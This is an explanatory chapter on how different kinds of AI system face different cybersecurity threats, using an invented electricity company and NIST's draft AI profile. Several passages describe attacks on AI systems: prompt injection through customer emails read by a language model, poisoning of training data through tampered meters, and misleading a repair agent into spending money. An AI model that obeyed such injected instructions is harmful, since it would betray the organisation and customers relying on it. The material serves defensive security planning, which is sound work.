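# Types of AI system and how their cybersecurity needs differ

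## What counts as an AI system, and what an attacker can want from one

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for software that does work people associate with judgement, such as forecasting demand, ranking documents, planning a schedule or writing a reply. Cybersecurity is the protection of computer systems, and the information in them, against people who would misuse them. A large organisation usually runs several kinds of AI, including some it bought, some it built and a few it may not know about because they came inside other products. The ways someone can attack these systems differ greatly. Anyone can type anything into a chatbot on a website, but a set of switching rules on a control-room computer takes no messages from the public, so an attacker who wants to change its advice has to reach the rules or the sensors that feed them.

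An AI system here means any system that uses AI to produce predictions, rankings, plans, content or actions, together with the software and data around it. The model is the trained part, whose behaviour comes from data rather than hand-written rules. Some AI systems have no model. For example, a program that applies switching rules written by engineers still counts as an AI system. The examples come from an invented electricity company that serves one region and runs seven AI systems.

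### What an attacker can want

Security specialists sort the harm an attacker can do by which of three properties it destroys: confidentiality, integrity or availability.

Confidentiality means that only authorized people can see certain information. The company's customer assistant, a chat program that uses a language model, can look up accounts. An attacker who gets it to reveal a stranger's address and payment history has broken confidentiality. The model itself can also be secret. Anyone who copies its weights, the numbers produced by training, has the whole model and can look for its weak points at leisure.

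Integrity means that information and behaviour stay as their owners intended. The company's scheduler decides which power stations run each hour, at the lowest cost it can find. Someone who feeds it false demand figures makes it start the wrong power stations without touching the program, which still does every step of the calculation correctly.

Availability means the system works when people need it. During a storm, thousands of customers ask the assistant when their power will return, and an attacker who floods it with long questions can keep them from getting an answer.

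An attacker often wants only the access that comes with an AI system. The company has a repair agent, a program that reads fault reports, orders parts and books crews. Its purchasing account is worth more to a thief than any information it holds about transformers.

AI systems can cause harm without an attacker. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that publishes much of the guidance security teams use, is updating its advice on handling incidents. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency is considering one part of the guidance for cybersecurity incidents and another for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, because a technically secure system can still give wrong answers or make unsafe decisions. Defenders care about both because the first sign of trouble, such as a strange schedule, looks the same in either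 case.

### Where an attacker can get in

A system's attack surface is every point where an outsider can affect it or take information from it. For the customer assistant, the obvious point is the chat window, but the surface also includes the help pages the assistant reads before it answers, the customer database, the supplier that hosts the model, and the screen where staff edit the assistant's instructions. A team that tests only the chat window leaves these other points untested.

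Much of that surface is untrusted input, which is data that someone outside the organisation's control can write or alter. It can come from equipment the organisation owns. The company owns its smart meters, but they are mounted on customers' walls, and a customer with a screwdriver can change what they report. Input also remains untrusted when it is copied into an internal document. If a clerk pastes a customer's email into an internal fault report, the repair agent that later reads the report is reading text written by an outsider.

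Privilege is what an account or program has permission to read, change or run, and it limits the damage a successful attack can do. If the assistant can read only the logged-in customer's record, a successful trick exposes little, but if its account can read the whole database, the same trick exposes every customer's record. When programs share an account, nobody can tell afterwards which one did what. A sample entry in NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), a set of slides for a public consultation, therefore recommends that each AI system have its own traceable identity and credentials.

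### Training a model and running it

Building a model and using it are separate activities, often done months apart and by different people. In the most common form of training, a program feeds the model many examples, compares each output with the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. After many rounds, the developers stop adjusting the weights and put the model into use. Running the model, called inference, uses these fixed weights to turn new input into an output.

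Attackers can attack a system during training or after deployment. In an evasion attack, they change an input so that a deployed system misjudges it, and the effect normally ends with that input. In a poisoning attack, they plant data that a system will later learn from or retrieve. If the planted data reaches the training set, every later user gets the altered model. A system whose model is never retrained can still be poisoned through documents it retrieves while running. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, uses the stage at which an attack occurs as one of its main criteria for classifying it.

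At the electricity company, the two stages overlap. Its detector, which flags unusual readings from meters and from the control network, retrains every month on the previous month's data. A customer who tampers with a meter this month therefore also alters a small part of next month's training data. The company can inspect that data, but it bought the language model behind its customer assistant from a supplier and has to rely on the supplier's account of what that model was trained on.

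### NIST's list of types

NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), published as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies the agency's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It gives eight examples of types of AI system in common use and leaves the list open to additions. All seven of the company's systems fit somewhere in the list.

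| Type in the draft | What such a system produces | At the electricity company |
|---|---|---|
| Large language models | Answers, summaries and other text | Customer assistant |
| Generative AI systems | Text, code, images, video, audio | Code generator that programmers use for the billing software |
| Domain-specific optimisation systems | Schedules and allocations | Scheduler for the power stations |
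| Prediction and anomaly detection systems | Forecasts and alarms | Detector for meters and the control network |
| Expert systems | Conclusions from a rule base, a set of hand-written if-then rules | Switching adviser, which tells control-room staff which breakers to open after a fault |
| Data mining, "big data" and recommendation systems | Patterns and suggestions | Document search, when it suggests similar past repairs |
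| Search engines | Ranked results | Document search, when an engineer looks for a manual |
| Automated and agentic systems | Actions | Repair agent |

The eight example types overlap, most clearly where a language model is also a generative system. They do not yet amount to a consistent taxonomy of AI, though NIST reported that people at its January 2026 workshop said the profile was on track to provide one for use across industries.

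### Why a type is not a technique

Megas and colleagues separately list five families of techniques used in AI systems. Statistical machine learning fits a model to data, and includes regression, clustering, decision trees and deep neural networks. Logic and symbolic reasoning draws conclusions from explicit rules. Heuristic search and planning works through possible sequences of steps, using a rule of thumb to choose which to try first. The draft's example is A* search, a standard method for finding the shortest route. Reinforcement learning improves a system's behaviour through rewards, which chatbot developers often base on people's ratings of the answers. Ensembles, hybrids and neuro-symbolic systems combine several methods.

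A type describes the job a system does, and a technique is one way of doing that job. The company could build its meter detector in at least three ways. An engineer could write a rule that flags any household whose consumption halves within a week. A clustering program could group similar households and flag those that fit no group. A neural network could predict the next reading and flag the household if the actual reading is far off. All three are anomaly detectors with the same inputs, and a customer who steals electricity wants to look normal to all three. But the hand-written rule has no training data to poison, and an auditor can check it in a minute. The other two learn from readings that customers can influence, and nobody can check a neural network by reading it line by line.

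Different types of AI system can also use the same technique. The customer assistant and the code generator both use neural networks, and the document search may too. Someone who knows only that a system "uses a neural network" does not know who writes its input or what happens to its output, which determine much of the risk. An organisation's register of its AI systems should therefore record both type and technique.

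The draft's list of techniques is imprecise in places. It puts inductive logic programming under logic, though the method learns rules from examples. A system that uses it can look hand-made because its if-then rules are easy to read, but an attacker could have poisoned its training data.

### A draft without a definition

The draft does not define AI. Megas and colleagues explain that the term has meant different things at different times and in different settings. They also want the document to stay useful for a long time in a field that changes quickly, so they leave readers free to apply the profile to AI in "the broadest sense of the term". A footnote does, though, repeat a definition from another NIST framework: an engineered or machine-based system that, for given objectives, generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments.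 Read literally, this definition might include a relay that opens a breaker when the current passes a limit, which few engineers would call AI.

The unsettled line between AI systems and other software probably matters less to defenders than it seems to, because both need much of the same protection. NIST's slides describe the controls for AI systems as largely similar to those for any software. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the April consultation gives the example that encrypting a model's weights is no different from encrypting other data in cold storage. Some commenters on the draft objected that language models bring prompt attacks, theft of weights and risks from training data, which go beyond standard controls. The objection is strongest for prompts and training data, since ordinary software seldom takes its behaviour from either. It is weaker for stolen weights, because access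 control and encryption provide much of the protection.

Megas and colleagues also write that AI behaviour and vulnerabilities tend to be more opaque and harder to predict than in other computer systems, and that some weaknesses are inherent in the model or its training data. This describes the customer assistant well but hardly describes the switching adviser, whose rules an engineer can print out and check. Because NIST's list is so broad, general statements like these are risky and need checking for each type of system.

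### Three focus areas, and where the draft stands

The draft has three focus areas. Secure covers protecting an organisation's own AI systems, their supply chains, and the data and other systems they rely on. Defend covers using AI for security work, such as finding the few alerts that matter among a large number. Thwart covers withstanding attackers who use AI, for instance to write convincing fraudulent emails, which even firms with no AI of their own receive. Barbara Cuthill, who co-wrote the draft, expects every organisation to have to address all three, ExecutiveGov reported.

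One system can fall under two areas. The company's detector belongs to Defend when it watches the control network for intruders, but it also belongs to Secure because it is an AI system that needs protection. An intruder who can stop it from detecting them has removed a defence. Secure is the main subject from here on.

NIST started the project with a concept paper in February 2025, a workshop in April and three working sessions in August and September. It published the preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and received more than 1,400 comments by the 30 January 2026 deadline. The draft ranks each security outcome by priority on a scale of one to three. In its *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the May consultation, NIST said it would prefer to drop the ranking, partly because priorities differ between sectors and soon go out of date. It would also prefer to add points about agents in selected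 places rather than write a separate section on them.

An executive order of 29 September 2026 requires US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their documents and on their websites. The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, keeps the existing legal definition of AI for now and does not require agencies to change older documents.

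Anyone looking for NIST's guidance now needs both the old and new names. The project page for NIST's Cyber AI Profile is now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, but the December 2025 draft keeps its old title. NIST's control overlays are standard sets of security measures adapted to particular kinds of AI system. On 20 October, NIST renamed them from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS). Newer publications, such as NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), use the new term.

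When NIST released the preliminary draft, it planned to publish an initial public draft in 2026. It had not done so by mid-November 2026, when the project page still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". NIST also plans a third workshop, possibly a second public draft, and a final version, so the list of types may still change.

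## How to decide what type a system is

Suppose the electricity company buys a program that monitors the control network, uses a language model to read the logs, and disconnects any computer that behaves oddly. Under the list from Megas and colleagues, it counts as a large language model, an anomaly detection system, and an automated or agentic system. All three labels are correct because the first describes a component of the program, the second its purpose, and the third its degree of authority.

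The rest of the list is just as mixed. "Expert system" describes where the behaviour comes from and "generative" describes what comes out, while "big data" describes little more than a quantity. None of the eight names describes who can write to the system's inputs, although many attacks depend on exactly that. Someone filling in a register can therefore leave the names aside at first and answer four questions about each system:

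1. Where does its behaviour come from: rules, an objective function or training data?
2. What comes out: a score, a ranking, a plan, content or an action?
3. Who can write to its inputs?
4. What can its output change before a person approves it?

### Where the behaviour comes from

A practical test is to ask what the maintainers would change if the system kept giving bad answers. For the switching adviser, an engineer would edit a rule. For the scheduler, an analyst would adjust the objective function, which is the quantity the program tries to minimise or maximise (here, the total cost of running the power stations). For the detector, the data team would have to retrain the model on different readings. An attacker who wants a lasting change in behaviour has to gain access to the same rules, objective function or training process.

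Many systems have more than one source of behaviour. The scheduler needs a demand forecast from a trained model. The customer assistant's behaviour comes mostly from training data, but staff also write instructions that the model reads before each conversation. The model usually follows these instructions, but not always, so an auditor can't treat them like the rules in the adviser's rule base. The register should list every source and, for anything trained, how often it is retrained.

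### What comes out

A score is a number or verdict about one item, such as how unusual a meter reading is. A ranking puts existing items in order. A plan is a set of steps or allocations that have to fit together. Content is new text, code, images or sound. An action is a change the system itself makes somewhere else, such as placing an order.

People notice some bad outputs much sooner than others. An engineer who searches for a transformer manual and gets a holiday calendar sees the mistake at once, but a schedule that costs three per cent more than it should is hard to spot because it looks like any other.

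How much harm an output can do depends on more than its form. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which interpret the European Union's AI Act, divide outputs into predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. Under the guidelines, a recommendation becomes a decision if software applies it automatically. For example, "Open breaker 14" is a recommendation if it appears on an operator's screen, but a decision if software sends it directly to the breaker.

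### Who can write to the inputs

For each input, the assessor traces the data back to a person or a sensor, then records the least trusted person who could alter it. Training data, retrieved documents and settings all count as inputs. People often stop too early, at the last internal system. For example, the repair agent's fault reports come from the company's own database, but some contain pasted customer emails.

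NIST's (2026) draft outline of its control overlay for predictive AI includes two use cases that differ on this point. One system predicts equipment failures from an organisation's proprietary sensor data. The other screens job applicants from their résumés, which NIST calls public-facing input. The overlay covers both as predictive AI, but only the second is designed to take input from strangers. The word "proprietary" gives less assurance than it seems to, though, as the electricity company's meter readings show.

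### What the output can change before a person approves it

The answer should come from the permissions on the system's account, rather than from the manual or what the system has done so far. If the repair agent's account can place orders of any size, the entry should be "orders of any size", even if the agent has bought only fuses.

Approval counts only if the person can see what they are approving, has time to consider it and is free to refuse. A dispatcher who clicks "confirm" on two hundred crew bookings in a shift has little time to consider each one, so most of those clicks don't count as approval.

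Two kinds of effect are easy to overlook. One is disclosure, which belongs in this column because nobody can take back the information once the customer assistant has shown someone an account record, even though nothing in the database changes. The other is a low score from the detector, which is what an electricity thief or an intruder wants. A person investigates when a high score raises an alarm, but nobody investigates a low score, so it takes effect without any approval.

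### The company's register

Most type names follow from the answers, and a system gets every name that fits. A system that applies rules is an expert system, and one that works from an objective function is an optimiser. A trained model that produces scores is a predictor or detector, one that produces rankings is a search or recommendation system, and one that produces content is a generative system, and often a language model too. A system is an agent if a model in it chooses and carries out a series of tool calls towards a goal, where a tool is a function outside the model, such as sending mail.

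The company's code generator came in a package that also makes voice recordings for the outage phone line. The two parts have different inputs and effects, so they get separate rows.

| System and type | Behaviour comes from | What comes out | Least trusted writer | Changes before approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching adviser (expert system) | Rules | Plan: which breakers to open after a fault | Anyone who can reach the field sensors or the rule file | Nothing |
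| Scheduler (optimiser containing a predictor) | Objective function; training data for the demand forecast | Plan: what each power station produces | Customers, whose meter readings feed the forecast | Output of stations already running; an operator approves starts and stops |
| Detector (anomaly detector) | Training data, renewed monthly | Score for each reading or network event | Customers, through their meters | Which readings and events nobody looks at |
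| Document search (search and recommendation) | Training data | Ranking of manuals and past repairs | Contractors who file repair notes | Nothing |
| Customer assistant (language model) | Training data; staff instructions | Content: answers | Anyone who opens the chat window | What customers read, including account details |
| Code generator (generative, language model) | Training data | Content: code | Authors of outside code that the programmers use | Nothing; a programmer reviews the code |
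| Voice generator, same package (generative) | Training data | Content: recordings | Staff who write outage notices | What callers hear |
| Repair agent (agent, language model) | Training data; staff instructions | Actions | Anyone whose words reach a fault report | Orders below a spending limit; crew bookings |

The customer assistant and the repair agent are the same type of system if we classify them only by where their behaviour comes from. Strangers can write to both, but the two systems differ in what they can do. A stranger could mislead the assistant into giving a bad answer or revealing someone's account details, and could mislead the agent into spending the company's money.

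The last column measures only a system's authority, so a system marked "Nothing" can still do harm. The switching adviser can't open a breaker, but when a storm has cut power to half a district, an operator will probably follow its advice without much checking. The company should note separately how much damage a bad output would do once a person acts on it.

Some cells will be hard to fill. If the supplier of the assistant's model won't describe its training data, "unknown" is the right entry, because whoever negotiates the next contract will then know to ask about it.

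### How other schemes sort the same systems

The company could have used an existing scheme instead of the four questions. NIST's catalogue of attacks divides AI systems into predictive and generative. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes five situations for which the agency is writing control overlays: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems and AI developers. Legal definitions, such as the AI Act's, separate AI from other software. The company's systems would be classified as follows.

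| System | Attack catalogue | Control overlays | AI Act definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching adviser | No place | No place | Probably AI |
| Scheduler | Only its forecast: predictive | Only its forecast: predictive | Unclear |
| Detector | Predictive | Predictive | AI, unless it uses only simple statistics |
| Document search | Predictive, if a trained model does the ranking | Predictive | AI, if a trained model does the ranking |
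| Customer assistant | Generative | Generative | AI |
| Code and voice generators | Generative | Generative | AI |
| Repair agent | Generative | Single agent | AI |

#### Predictive and generative

The split between predictive and generative systems works well for choosing which attacks to study. For predictive systems, NIST covers evasion, poisoning and attacks on privacy. For generative systems, it covers poisoning and attacks through prompts, including prompt injection, in which a language model follows instructions in text it was only meant to process. Most predictive models can't follow an instruction hidden in their input because they learn only a boundary between classes, such as normal and suspicious readings.

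The split is less reliable when a generative model does a predictive job. NIST mentions one such job, sentiment analysis, which means judging whether a text is positive or negative. Suppose the company used the assistant's language model to score complaint emails by urgency. The system would look predictive from its output, so a reviewer might check only for evasion and poisoning. But a customer could write "mark this as most urgent" in an email, and the model might follow that instruction. Prompt injection is possible here because the component is a language model, and the damage depends on how the score is used.

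Conversely, a reader who looked up only the generative half of the catalogue could miss energy-latency attacks, in which someone sends queries that take the model unusual amounts of time and power to process. The index lists these attacks only under predictive systems, but an attacker can slow the customer assistant in much the same way.

The catalogue covers attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, so it leaves out rule bases and optimisers. That limit is reasonable for its purpose, but an organisation that used the catalogue as an inventory would miss the switching adviser and most of the scheduler.

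#### The use cases of the control overlays

The overlays handle agents better than the catalogue does, because they cover agents separately instead of under generative AI. A system that spends money needs different controls from one that only writes text, even if both contain the same model. The use case for developers differs from the others because it describes the reader's role, not a type of system. The company would use it mainly to judge its suppliers. NIST kept the same five use cases when it renamed the project.

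"Predictive" is a very wide category in this scheme. NIST includes recommendation services and automated decisions such as credit underwriting. In the equipment-failure use case in NIST's outline, the system also creates work orders automatically. The company's repair agent does more or less the same, but it would come under a different overlay.

The distinction is sound, but it depends on who chose the steps. In the predictive system, a designer decided in advance that a high risk score leads to a work order, so an attacker who corrupts the score can cause needless work orders or prevent necessary ones. In the repair agent, the model decides which tool to call next, so an attacker who influences the model may be able to use any tool the agent's account allows. Despite its name, the predictive system can act before a person approves, as the agent can.

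The overlays have no use case for rule bases or optimisers either. This matters less than it might, because the overlays supplement a general catalogue of security controls, and NIST assumes that an organisation already applies a standard set from it. The switching adviser still gets password rules, access limits and change records, but no advice specific to rule bases.

#### What counts as an agent

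NIST describes agents as able to "understand context, reason, plan, adapt, and execute tasks". Someone filling in a register can check whether a system can execute tasks by looking at what its account is allowed to do. The other abilities are much harder to check, and a chat program with no tools might seem to have most of them. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a survey of eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks, including NIST's, found that definitions throughout these documents confuse what a model can do with how an agentic system is built, and describe predicting likely next words as if it were deliberation. To decide what type a system is, it is enough to know which tools the model can call and whether the model chooses the sequence of steps.

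Even the words "agent" and "agentic" vary in meaning. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose definition of AI many governments have adapted, distinguishes them in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*. It describes an AI agent as a system that perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy, using tools as needed. It says "agentic AI" generally means several coordinated agents that divide up a task and work on it over long periods. The repair agent is an AI agent but not agentic AI under the OECD's usage, while Megas and colleagues would list it under "automated and agentic systems". A register can avoid this ambiguity by listing a system's tools and permissions.

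The OECD also suggests that future typologies could distinguish systems by autonomy, adaptiveness, domain of operation and scale of impact. Autonomy is close to the question about approval, and adaptiveness is the reason to record how often a model is retrained. Scale of impact would fill the gap that the switching adviser exposed. None of the four covers who can write to the inputs, perhaps because the OECD writes more for policymakers than for security teams.

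#### Definitions that only say yes or no

The OECD's revised definition of an AI system is close to the one in the NIST draft's footnote, but adds that the system infers from its input how to generate outputs. The OECD definition covers both machine learning and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems. The AI Act uses almost the same words. ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard for AI terminology, defines inference as reasoning from known premises to conclusions, and a note adds that a premise can be a fact, a rule, a model, a feature or raw data, as the European Commission quotes it. The switching adviser easily meets this definition of inference.

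Such definitions don't cleanly separate AI from other software. The European Commission counts expert systems as AI but excludes software that only executes rules written by people. The adviser probably counts as AI because, unlike a relay that opens at a fixed current, it combines rules to reach conclusions about faults that nobody described in advance.

The company's scheduler is harder to classify. The guidelines list "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques, but say that systems which speed up or approximate established optimisation methods may fall outside the definition. One example of an excluded system is a satellite network that uses machine learning to predict traffic and then allocates power and bandwidth. The scheduler is very nearly the same, except that it predicts electricity demand. But the guidelines also treat a system that estimates energy consumption from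 smart meters, weather and consumer behaviour as AI. The scheduler's forecasting component could therefore be an AI system while the scheduler as a whole is not.

When the guidelines first came out, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, objected in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that logistic regression falls within the Act's definition. The guidelines name this simple statistical method, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, among the traditional methods in their passage on exclusions. Whether the Act covers it makes no difference to a security team, because logistic regression learns from data, NIST lists it among the predictive models in its catalogue, and someone who can alter the data can poison the result.

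The European Commission says the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act, even though they meet its definition. The company can record each system's legal status in a separate column, but it shouldn't use that column to decide which systems go into the register.

### How sorting goes wrong

#### Trusting the product's label

A supplier may call a program an "agent" when it can only answer questions, or "analytics" when it also opens work orders. If the company copies these labels into its register, it will spend effort securing the first program and overlook the second. The usual sign that someone copied the label is an entry that repeats the supplier's brochure. A better sign is that nobody can name the account the system logs in with, which means nobody looked up its permissions.

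#### Missing AI inside bought software

Suppose a routine update adds a summary button to the software that the electricity company's crews use for work orders. The button uses a language model run by a firm the company has never dealt with. The company doesn't register an AI system because nobody there bought one.

The draft by Megas and colleagues covers AI built into other systems, whether an organisation builds or buys it, and gives the example of AI that balances demand across a power grid. In a law firm's note on the draft, *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, Farmer (2026) warns that outside tools and services increasingly contain AI and that customers need to check how those tools use data and what security they have.

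NIST reports that participants at its January workshop suggested AI bills of materials, which list the models, data and other components inside a product. These would help with the summary button if the supplier kept the list up to date. They wouldn't help with "shadow AI", another concern at the workshop, which usually means tools that staff use without telling the organisation. To find those, the company has to look at its network traffic and ask people. Regular connections to a model provider that no register entry explains are a strong sign that the register is missing a system.

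#### Recording one type for a mixed system

If the register listed the scheduler only as an optimiser, a reviewer would check the cost figures and the limits on each power line, but nobody would check who can alter the readings that train the demand forecast. If the scheduler then produced an odd schedule, the reviewer would find the costs and limits correct and might conclude that the schedule was simply the cheapest.

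An easier way to notice the error before an incident is to see that the entry has two sources of behaviour but only one type. NIST says an organisation that uses several types of AI can use several overlays together. The company should therefore give each component its own type and keep one entry for the permissions of the whole system.

#### Not sorting again after an update

Suppose the switching adviser has a setting for severe storms that sends its steps straight to the breakers, and a supervisor turns it on. The rules and version number stay the same, so the company's usual software checks don't detect the change. But the adviser's recommendations have become decisions in the European Commission's sense, and the entry "Nothing" in the last column of the register is now wrong.

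The evidence would be operations in the breaker log with no operator's name beside them. A routine check could find the problem sooner by comparing dates. If any permission is newer than the register entry, someone has to answer the approval question again. Better still, whoever grants a permission or changes such a setting should have to update the register in the same step, because a yearly review could leave the entry wrong for months.

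## Expert systems and other rule-based systems

The electricity company's switching adviser has a hand-written rule base, a list of facts about the current situation (such as which breakers have tripped), and an inference engine, the program that applies the rules to the facts. The engine usually comes from a supplier and contains nothing specific to electricity. A fault in any of these three parts can produce bad advice.

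### How three rules produce one piece of advice

Suppose a tree falls on a power line. Breaker 12, at the start of the line, trips automatically, and the adviser receives four facts: breaker 12 has tripped, its relay recorded a very high current, sensor A further along the line recorded the same surge, and sensor B beyond it recorded none. Three rules matter here:

1. If a breaker has tripped and its relay recorded a very high current, the line has a short circuit.
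2. If the line has a short circuit, and one sensor recorded the surge but the next one did not, the damage is between those two sensors.
3. If the damage is between two sensors, advise opening the breakers on both sides of that stretch.

The engine looks for a rule whose conditions all hold. At first only rule 1 qualifies, because rule 2 requires a short circuit and the facts don't yet include one. The engine applies rule 1 and adds "short circuit on this line" to the facts. Now rule 2 qualifies, and the engine adds "damage between A and B". That satisfies rule 3, so the adviser recommends opening breakers 14 and 15. No rule can add anything more, so the engine stops.

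Engineers call this forward chaining. Some engines instead use backward chaining, which starts from a question ("is the damage between A and B?") and looks for rules and facts that would answer it.

If several rules apply at once, the engine needs an order in which to run them, which engineers often set with priority numbers. Anyone who can change those numbers can change the system's advice without editing a rule, so the numbers need the same protection as the rules.

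### Where organisations use rules

Security teams use rule-based systems heavily. The program Suricata compares network traffic with signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks. Security information and event management (SIEM) systems collect logs from a whole organisation and apply alert rules to them, many of which come from a public collection called Sigma. *RulePilot* (2025) attributes the wide use of detection rules to their low running costs and easily explained results. Banks also use rules to stop suspicious payments, hospitals use them to warn about drug interactions, and factories use them to advise operators when a machine overheats.

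Many of these systems don't chain rules. A Sigma detection rule, for example, normally checks each log record without reference to earlier ones. Much of the public evidence about rule-based systems comes from security monitoring, where outsiders produce much of the input. That evidence applies less directly to the switching adviser, which reads the company's own sensors.

### Inputs that no rule matches

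A rule covers only the cases its author described. In *You Cannot Escape Me*, Uetz, Herzog and colleagues (2023) examined 292 Sigma rules that look for malicious activity when a program starts on a Windows computer. They could evade 110 of the rules completely, performing the same malicious action without triggering the rule, and another 19 in part, which makes 44 per cent altogether. They suspected that 51 more could be evaded but couldn't confirm it. Another 12 rules were broken and didn't detect what they were meant to detect.

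The team also trained a detector to spot events that resemble those covered by a rule but don't match it. It caught 358 of 512 evasions, or 70 per cent, and raised no false alarms on about 74.4 million harmless events from a large company's network. That is a very good result, but the harmless events came from machines that mostly ran a web browser and related programs, and an ordinary office network would be more varied. The researchers also created the evasions themselves in a test environment, so the 70 per cent figure doesn't show how well the detector would work against attackers trying to evade it as well as the rules.

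The switching adviser can fail in a similar way without anyone rewriting an attack. Rule 2 requires that the second sensor, B, recorded no surge. If sensor B is broken, or someone has cut its radio link, some engines treat the missing reading as "no surge". The adviser would then place the damage between A and B even if the tree had fallen beyond B, and the crew would search the wrong stretch of line. The engineers can prevent this by giving each sensor a third possible value, "unknown", and adding a rule that alerts the operator when a sensor has that value.

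### Edits to the rule base

Someone with write access to the rule file can delete a rule or add an exception, and the change affects every later decision. The system doesn't crash, and it still answers most questions sensibly.

People authorised to edit the rules can also weaken them. When a security rule raises too many false alarms, an analyst adds an exclusion, a condition under which the rule no longer raises an alarm. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) counted 1,642 revisions that added exclusions to the Sigma collection over nine years and 304 that removed them. They estimate that 86.7 per cent of exclusions remain in force after three years. Their plausible explanation is that analysts review a rule when it raises alarms, and an exclusion removes the alarms that would have prompted a review.

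An intruder with no special permissions could satisfy 64.1 per cent of the exclusions that name a file or its location, just by choosing the right filename. Of the 329 attack techniques the collection covers, 84 have only one rule each, and exclusions on those rules last about as long as any others. These figures are approximate because they come from a program that compares versions of the rules, which one author checked by hand on a sample of 120 changes. A company's private rules may be better or worse.

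### Disclosure, slow matching and flaws in the engine

An attacker who has the rules can test an attack against them in private. Uetz and colleagues point out that anyone can do this with Sigma, because its rules are public. Secrecy gives only partial protection, because an outsider who can submit many cases may infer a rule from the answers. If a bank blocks transfers above a fixed amount, a few attempts will reveal roughly what that amount is. Publishing rules also lets outsiders find mistakes. The Sigma maintainers fixed four broken rules in response to the researchers' reports. A company can reasonably use public rules and keep its own thresholds and exclusions private.

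Some inputs make matching very slow. A rule that compares every pair of alarms to find related faults has about 500,000 pairs to check when there are 1,000 alarms, and about 50 million when there are 10,000. A storm could set off that many alarms, and so could someone who can trigger false ones. With complicated text patterns, matching time can grow even faster as the input gets longer. Limits on input size and on the time each rule may take will keep the system running, but the engineers also have to decide what happens when a limit is reached. If the engine silently skips a slow rule, an attacker can disable the rule by making it slow.

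The engine can also have ordinary software flaws. Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program in Windows, uses signatures among other methods. A flaw in its engine called RoguePlanet let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the computer, according to Spider's Web's *Niech ktoś zatrudni dorosłych do pracy nad Windowsem. Najnowsza awaria to kpina* (2026). A researcher published a way around Microsoft's fix, and Microsoft confirmed the new vulnerability. In September 2026 the researcher reported a bypass of the latest fix too, according to Ofonagoro's *Microsoft Defender Falls Into a Patch-and-Bypass Cycle* (2026). Better signatures can't fix such flaws. The defences are to patch the engine promptly and give it only the privileges it needs.

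### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that runs on customers' computers. Besides trained models, Falcon uses matching rules that CrowdStrike's engineers write and send out between software releases. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how two new rules crashed Windows computers on 19 July 2024.

In February, CrowdStrike had introduced a type of rule with 21 fields to match, but the code on customers' computers supplied only 20 values. This caused no trouble for months because every rule of this type accepted any value in field 21, so the engine never read that field. The 12 automated test cases also accepted any value there, so they didn't expose the mismatch. Then one of the July rules required a specific value in field 21. The program that checks rules before release was written as if all 21 values would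 be supplied, so it passed the rule. On customers' computers, the engine tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20 and read memory beyond the end of the list. The engine ran inside the core of Windows, so the error crashed the whole computer.

The outage hit more than 8 million Windows devices, according to Candid.Technology. Ten days later, about 99 per cent of the usual number of Windows machines running Falcon were back online.

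The crash shows why rules need as much testing as code, although CrowdStrike is technically correct to describe its rules as configuration data. Each new version of Falcon goes through Microsoft's certification tests with the rule files that exist at that time, so the tests could not have covered a rule that an engineer wrote months later.

### Compared with a trained model

The switching adviser gives the same advice every time it is given the same facts, rules and priorities. An engineer can replay a fault from last winter and watch each step. The company's detector, however, may score the same meter reading differently after its monthly retraining.

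The engine can also record which rule produced each conclusion, whereas a neural network has no comparable list of reasons. An operator who doubts the advice to open breakers 14 and 15 can trace it back through the three rules to the four original facts, and may find that sensor B has been offline for a week.

An engineer can delete a bad rule, while a team that finds poisoned training data often has to retrain the model. But deleting one rule can disable others. If someone deleted rule 1 because it gave wrong results for one kind of relay, rules 2 and 3 would stop working, since no other rule detects a short circuit on the line, and the adviser would give no advice and show no error.

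Even switching off a rule can expose a fault in the engine. On 5 December 2025, engineers at Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites, used a kill switch meant for faulty rules to disable some test rules. They had never used the switch on that type of rule, and doing so triggered a bug that had been in the engine for years. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28 per cent of the web traffic it served.

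### Checks for a rule base

#### Version control and a second approver

Version control keeps every earlier version of the rules and records who changed what. The company should configure it to block any release that a second person hasn't approved, so that one stolen account isn't enough to alter the adviser. Comparing the approved rules daily with the file on the control-room computer would reveal a change that bypassed this process.

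Each exclusion should also have a stated reason, an owner and an expiry date. For existing exclusions, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest starting with those that are both broad and easy for an intruder to satisfy. These make up 12.3 per cent of the exclusions that name a file or location.

#### Tests for each rule

Every rule needs at least one test case that should trigger it and a similar one that shouldn't. Without the first, a broken rule can look the same as one that has had nothing to detect. Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues (2025), in *Ruling the Unruly*, studied about 290,000 versions of rules in use at a commercial security centre and found that the vast majority never triggered. The harmless test case helps catch false alarms. In May 2026, Microsoft Defender flagged certificates from DigiCert, a company that vouches for the identity of websites, as malware, according to SC Media's *Microsoft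 Defender bug causing crashes resolved*.

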